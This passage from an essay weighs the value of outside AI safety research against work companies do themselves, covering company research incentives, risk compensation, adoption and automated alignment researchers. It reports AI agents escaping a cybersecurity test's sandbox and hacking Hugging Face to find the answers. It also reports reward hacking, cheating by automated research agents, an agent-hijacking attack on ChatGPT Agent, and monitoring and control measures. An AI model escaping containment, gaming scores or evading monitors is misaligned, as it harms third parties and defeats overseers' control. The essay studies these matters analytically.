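Technology companies might respond to more advocacy by spending more on lobbying. The author expects this to cost the companies more than it costs the advocates, partly because the public distrusts the companies. Demonstrations that a model is misaligned are a mixed case because they raise awareness of the risk but also let companies catch problems early. The author also sees value in people at AI companies who care about extinction, because they are less likely to accept measures that make a model look safe while teaching it to deceive.

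A related worry is that safety work leads companies to take more risks, as better brakes may lead a driver to go faster. *Notes on risk compensation* starts with a game in which a lab chooses how much safety work to do and how capable to make its system, and outsiders then add safety work of their own. If the lab's choices don't depend on what outsiders will do, more outside work always raises the chance of survival. But a real lab can anticipate the help and build a more dangerous system. When the extra danger exactly cancels the benefit, compensation is 100%, and above 100% the help does net harm.

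That can happen if a developer has a limit on the risk it will accept. Suppose it releases a system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe to be below 5%, and it holds one back at 8%. Outside research then lowers the risk to 4%, the developer releases the system, and the world faces a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. But if the developer would have released the system at 8% anyway, the same research halves the risk. The notes on risk compensation include the caveat that it isn't obvious whether the effect matters much for AI. That depends on whether companies would actually hold a system back.

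### What companies choose to study

To estimate displacement in each research area, we need to know what companies study and why. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on developing safe AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse. Companies leave some research unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

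| Area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Moderate: attracts technical staff and may help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | Strong: lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators increasingly ask for them |
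| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak for now: restrictions may make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong: customers want fewer false answers |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Moderate: similar methods help with privacy law |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: pays off late, if at all |
| Model organisms | 1 | Weak: may cause alarm or create legal liability |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | Mixed: useful for products, but blame is hard to assign |
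| Control | 0 | Weak: mainly lets companies use models they can't fully trust |

The strengths in the last column simplify a longer discussion, and they don't always match the number of papers. Almost any customer would value honesty, yet only three papers were mainly about it. The methods may have been too immature, or companies may not have published their best results. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps more because of its history and values than because of incentives that all companies share.

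Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. Safety by design includes agent foundations and attempts to prove mathematically that a system is safe. They expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising.

That forecast has held up well. The nonprofit Redwood Research developed much of the early work on control, including a distinction between models that a company can trust to monitor others and more capable models that it can't. In the interview with Wiblin, Shah named this as the outside research that had helped DeepMind most. He expected DeepMind to rely on arguments based on control in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe even if it is misaligned. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, he said, so Redwood's work partly replaced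 what the company would have done anyway. Redwood also added a better way to tell whether the monitoring works.

Outside work can be valuable even where companies have strong reasons to do their own, as with evaluations. A company that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass, and an organisation it hires to write them also has a reason to go easy on its customer. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should fund evaluations regardless of how many the companies run.

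*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study with a much broader definition of safety, which included the reliability of products already in use. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Just 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and only the universities still published research on ethics and bias.

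Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid research that might hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, since the universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-stakes areas. Outsiders often lack the data they need because companies control the records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail. A newcomer who studies harm from released products would displace little company research, but may not achieve much without those records.

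### The Hugging Face incident

Events in 2026 tested whether warning signs drive companies' safety efforts. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents exploited an unknown bug to escape the environment of a cybersecurity test they were taking. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the incident caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

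On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI restricted what its models could reach on the internet and began to monitor far more of their activity. If the monitoring raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause whatever the model is doing.

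OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, and its tighter security significantly delayed research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would meet higher standards even when this slowed its work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The effort continued after the first news coverage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

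A company started paying for safeguards after an alarming event, as the thermostat argument predicts. It chose work that protects its business, such as containment, monitoring and training models not to cheat. A charity that built OpenAI a monitoring system today would probably be paying for something the company would otherwise buy itself.

The same events are evidence against the idea that companies already do all the safety work that is in their interest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, and difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way out, among the things that went wrong. Reward hacking was one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had released ten years earlier. OpenAI had a decade's notice and a strong commercial interest in solving the problem, but had not solved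 it. Better containment in 2024 would have replaced work that OpenAI did only in the second half of 2026, so it could have protected people for about two years.

The equilibrium post attributes the incident to OpenAI's efforts, which had not kept up with its models' capabilities and were below the equilibrium. This may be right, but a theory that can explain both too little effort before an incident and a surge afterwards is hard to test. It would help to compare companies that had public incidents with similar companies that did not. If awareness drives effort, the companies without incidents should have increased their safety spending less, unless the news alarmed everyone equally.

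The incident was only one cause of OpenAI's response. On 7 August the company decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety policy. It then extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools. An assessment of the model, which is itself safety work, provided this warning without anyone being hacked. Some safety research prevents the alarming events that can prompt companies to act, but evaluations can also give them a reason to act.

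### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its safety commitments five months before the Hugging Face incident. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

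Shah had argued two months earlier that such promises don't bind companies. He told Wiblin that research changes too fast for a company to commit to particular actions years ahead. He pointed out that Anthropic had already softened earlier versions of its policy, and he thought the changes improved it. He would rather have outside experts with good access inspect what companies actually do.

The change is evidence against relying on companies to do safety work anyway, because it shows that competition can lower the standard a company sets for itself. It also affects the value of outside work. If Anthropic would have kept its pledge to pause, an outsider who supplied the missing safeguard might only have ended a pause sooner, like the research that reduced the risk from 8% to 4% in the earlier example. But if a company will continue either way, a better safeguard makes its system safer. The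 less willing a company is to stop, the less reason there is to fear that safety research will encourage it to take risks.

### Evidence from public research funding

Economists have long asked whether firms do less research when governments pay for more. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of studies and found that about a third reported that public funding displaced private research. It also criticised the studies for being unclear about what would have happened without the public money.

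Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make public funding look as if it attracted private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen's *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* tries to avoid this problem by using changes in military research budgets, which depend largely on politics and threats from abroad. It finds that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led to a roughly 5% increase in privately funded research.

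Displacement can also happen through wages. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so when the American government spent more, part of the money went into higher pay for the same people. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this could make research funding look 30 to 50% more effective than it was. Firms without government money also had to pay scientists more, which discouraged them from doing research.

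AI safety may be closer to Goolsbee's case when funding is used to hire experienced people. If a charity hires one of the field's few research managers away from a company's safety team, the manager was already doing much of the work the charity pays for. Training new managers avoids this problem. Companies can also displace university research. Transformer notes that companies and well-resourced non-profits increasingly do the safety research that might once have taken place in academia.

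These studies suggest that complete displacement is unlikely by default, but they can't settle the question for AI safety. Military research often leads to products that firms can sell, which gives them a reason to add their own money. Some safety research does too. For example, learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful. But a proof that some kind of system can't be made safe would give companies nothing to sell, and they might prefer not to fund it.

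### Where displacement is likely

Taken together, the evidence suggests very different values of *d* for different kinds of work. The judgements in the table are rough, and they concern work by outsiders from late 2026 onwards:

| Work | Displacement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training current models to refuse harmful requests | Nearly full | Companies need it in order to sell their products |
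| Monitoring and containing AI agents | High | Companies have paid for much more of it since the Hugging Face incident |
| Interpretability and control | Partial | Companies do both, but outsiders have contributed ideas that companies lacked |
| Independent evaluations | Low | A company can't provide an independent check on itself |
| Model organisms, interactions between AI systems, agent foundations | Low | Companies have weak or mixed incentives |
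| Treaty verification and policy advocacy | Close to none | Companies have little reason to do it, and may lobby against some of it |

Differences in *d* between projects could matter more than diminishing returns. If *d* is 0.9 for one project and 0.1 for another, and both have the same *m*, the second is worth nine times as much. By comparison, if returns are logarithmic, the value of a newcomer to the field fell by less than a factor of three between 2022 and 2025.

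A low *d* is not enough to make a project good. Companies may ignore agent foundations because the benefits would be public and distant, which is a reason for a charity to support it. But they may also ignore it because they don't think it will work. Even MIRI has moved away from the subject because it doubted that results would come in time. Then almost nobody else would have done the newcomer's work, but *m* could be close to zero.

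Doing the work early can also have a large benefit even when *d* is high. A company that would eventually develop a safeguard may do so only after an accident, as OpenAI did with much of its monitoring. The value of a project near the top of the table therefore depends on when the company would otherwise do it. A project the company would start next month is probably a waste, but one it would start in two years may be among the most valuable available if the company's models could do serious harm before then.

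## How acceptance can make further work more valuable

Companies that take safety seriously do more safety work themselves, which can make an outsider's work redundant, but they are also more likely to use what outsiders produce. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as better roads make a car more useful. The strongest argument for further safety work is that acceptance by mainstream machine learning brings complements the early field lacked, including developers willing to use results, experienced supervisors, competent reviewers, access to capable models, shared tools and governments able to act on findings.

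### A simple model of adoption

Willing developers probably matter most, because a safety method does nothing until somebody applies it to a real system. We can write this as

impact = quality of safety methods × chance that developers adopt them

Suppose that an extra researcher in a small, ignored field improves the methods by one unit, and that developers have a 10% chance of adopting them. The researcher adds 1 × 10% = 0.1 units of impact. As the field grows, the improvement from an extra researcher falls to half a unit, but the chance of adoption rises to 40%. A newcomer then adds 0.5 × 40% = 0.2 units, twice as much as the earlier researcher.

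A newcomer's work becomes more valuable when adoption of safety methods rises by a larger factor than the newcomer's contribution to those methods falls. If returns are logarithmic, the field's growth from 400 people to 1,100 divided that contribution by 2.75, so adoption would have had to rise by the same factor to compensate, for example from 10% to 27.5%. We don't know whether it did, because nobody has measured how often developers adopt safety methods. Adoption also can't exceed 100%, so from 40% it could rise by at most a factor of 2.5, while the field could still grow tenfold.

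Displacement could also cancel the gain, since companies keen to use safety research may be keen to do it themselves. Suppose the displaced share *d* was 0.1 when adoption was 10%. Multiplying by (1 − *d*) reduces the early researcher's contribution to 0.09 units. The newcomer's contribution falls from 0.2 units to the same level when *d* reaches 0.55. Acceptance therefore helps most with work that companies will use but can't do themselves, such as independent evaluation.

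The model treats quality and adoption as separate, but a cheap and obviously effective method is easier to get adopted. In the interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah said he would feel fairly good about getting everyone to use a technique that came with something like a proof, unless it was very costly. He didn't expect one, though, and thought experts would disagree about what works. He also thought a company might well choose a worse technique even when a better one was cheaper.

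Shah also expected that much of the important knowledge would never appear in papers. This might include how to instruct the people who rate a model's answers, or how to divide effort between red-teaming and interpretability. He therefore expected most of his own impact to come from advising a company on which methods to use. Such advice increases the adoption of methods rather than their quality, and it becomes more valuable as researchers produce more good methods.

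### What companies have adopted

Some of the clearest cases of adoption involve government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

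The British AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. The institute then tested the new version, and the process repeated. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the partnership as a success. OpenAI might also have found some of the flaws later without help.

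Advice about methods has had a more mixed reception. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations on how OpenAI should assess the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. We can't use 9 out of 17 as the adoption rate in our model, because a company is much more likely to follow advice it has asked for than a paper it comes across. The count also doesn't show whether the eight rejected recommendations were the most expensive to carry out.

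It can be hard to tell how much a company owes to outsiders, as with Redwood Research's work on control and DeepMind's monitoring. It is harder still with inoculation prompting, in which a developer tells a model during training that some bad behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, is acceptable in that setting, so that the model is less likely to start misbehaving more widely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has used the method to train its commercial models. On its alignment blog, Anthropic credits another team with naming the method but says the two groups studied it at the same time, so Anthropic would probably have had it without the other team's work.

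In most of these cases, outsiders helped a company do something it already wanted to do. These cases are good evidence that companies will fix a flaw when someone shows it to them, but weak evidence that they would adopt a method that made their products much slower or less useful.

### Access to models and shared tools

Some safety research is possible only with capable models. Shah gave the example of using AI systems to criticise one another's answers, which works better when the systems are more capable. Researchers also need a capable enough model to study misalignment by deliberately producing it in a test setting.

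Acceptance has made this easier for a few organisations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October 2026 METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Even a skilled outsider could not have done this work without the companies' permission. A newcomer benefits only by joining an organisation with that access, or by working on questions that can be studied with commercially available models. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, trained their own versions of two OpenAI models through a service the company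 sells.

Shared tools are complements in a different way, because a larger field has more people to use them. Suppose a tool saves every safety researcher one week a year. It saves 400 weeks in a field of 400 people and 1,100 weeks in a field of 1,100. If returns are logarithmic, the larger field saves 2.75 times as many weeks but each is worth 2.75 times less, so the tool is worth the same in both. If returns follow a square root, the tool is worth about 66% more in the larger field. Building tools can therefore remain as valuable as the field grows, while adding one more study becomes less valuable.

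Organisations use one another's tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that the British institute used a METR dataset of AI agents misbehaving to test how reliably different monitors caught them. Another example is Petri, an open-source program that holds long, adversarial conversations with a model to look for signs of misalignment.

### Supervisors, reviewers and governments

Established academics could relieve the shortage of supervisors. In the earlier example of a field with 100 mentors and 700 juniors, 200 juniors had nobody to supervise them. If acceptance brought in 40 professors who could each supervise five students, all 200 would have a supervisor. If it brought in only students, the shortage would get worse. Rising interest among students is therefore much less encouraging if professors don't become interested too.

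A larger field can also find more of its own mistakes. An earlier study trained models to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for teaching, and found no wider misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues, including that study's lead author, later found that such models did misbehave when a question resembled the training examples. Outside reviewers now also check some documents that no journal would handle. In 2026, for example, METR published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models.

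There is less evidence that governments have changed their own practice because of safety research. CAISI and the British institute improved a company's products, and METR's president gave written testimony to the United States Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident. A legislature that asks for expert evidence has taken a step towards acting on it, but hasn't changed the law by doing so. The case that governments make further safety research more valuable rests mainly on what they could do, such as requiring a safeguard that no company would adopt alone.

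### Which work should come early

The value of safety work also depends on when people do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct research on a risk is usually worth more when the risk is close, because it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. He called this problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may discover that she chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

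Other work is better done early. Changing direction, training people and improving an organisation all do more good the sooner they happen. Recruitment can grow exponentially because new members recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research that must proceed in stages also needs an early start, because each stage depends on the one before, though he was least sure how much this mattered. Overall, he found it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

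Most of these considerations have since shifted towards direct work. Researchers can now study the systems that companies are building, so nearsightedness is less of a problem. New recruits also have less time to contribute. If results are needed by 2030, someone who joins in 2026 has four years, compared with 16 for someone who joined in 2014. Ord expected recruitment to slow once the easiest people to reach had joined, and most people who write new safety papers now arrive without any known link to the safety community.

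Ord made an exception for early research that could earn academic credibility and so attract mainstream researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seems to have done this. Mainstream researchers now publish hundreds of safety papers a year, so making the subject respectable is a weaker reason to choose a project.

Setting the field's direction may still be as valuable as it was. Moving 1% of the field to a better topic would have redirected four people in 2022 and 11 in 2025, and very little conference research addresses scheming or control. But a large field may be harder to redirect, because students have already started their theses and funders have already made their grants. A larger field can also prepare for several possible futures at once. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio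 of work. With 1,100 people, some can work on safeguards for next year's models while others train researchers who may be needed in 2040.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI agents can pursue those directions, another human researcher may be less necessary, or may achieve much more.

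In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
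- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. On each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

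The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero unless the model improves on every benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of them. The rules also barred agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a more capable model, and disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

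The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it, and researchers at leading companies might have done better. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average.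 By Anthropic's account, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### Choosing problems and checking answers

Even with those reservations, the study is discouraging for a newcomer who wants to invent training methods for problems like these. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. The agents also did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

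Human ideas may still have helped, since both groups read the same literature. On the first problem in the list, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. The agents also depended on people to choose the problems and on benchmarks to measure success. When they had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise. A rare or newly discovered failure may have no benchmark. Automation makes building a good one more valuable, because agents may then find a partial fix within two days.

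Checking may become more valuable too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. There is no clear test for many judgements in alignment, such as how far good behaviour in an experiment predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

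People also have to judge how separate pieces of evidence fit together. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents built from the same model to share more blind spots than human researchers do, and a large volume of research could make those shared blind spots harder to see.

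Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a lucky score. The agents usually revealed their plans in their written reasoning, which future agents may not do. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that people may eventually be unable to follow the arguments they are supposed to check. Human checkers could therefore become more valuable for some years and then less valuable, unless researchers find better ways to supervise work they don't fully understand.

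For now, automation seems to favour people who can identify an important failure, measure it and recognise a misleading result. Junior researchers often learn these skills by doing the routine experiments that AI agents are taking over.

### Shallow adoption and lost credibility

A developer may adopt a method without getting much safety from it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, a problem that ordinary safety tests would have missed.

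Dubiński and colleagues found a similar weakness in inoculation prompting. The method prevented misbehaviour on standard tests, but instructions that resembled the training prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when those instructions meant the opposite. Training closer to Anthropic's own process reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers think the method may still be useful if developers know its limits.

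In the adoption model, only effective adoption counts. If half of the developers who adopt a method get no benefit from it, an apparent adoption rate of 40% is an effective rate of 20%. A newcomer who improves the methods by half a unit then adds 0.5 × 20% = 0.1 units, no more than the researcher in the small, ignored field.

The field could also lose the credibility it has gained. Outside evaluators now hold companies' secrets and run dangerous tests, so their mistakes matter more. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In July, the British institute noticed unusual data transfers during its evaluations of OpenAI models and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

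Close cooperation carries another risk. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this, but readers may still wonder what an evaluator could report if it found something alarming. If a serious leak or a suppressed finding pushed adoption back down to 10%, the field would still be crowded, so a newcomer would add 0.5 × 10% = 0.05 units, half as much as when hardly anyone took safety seriously.
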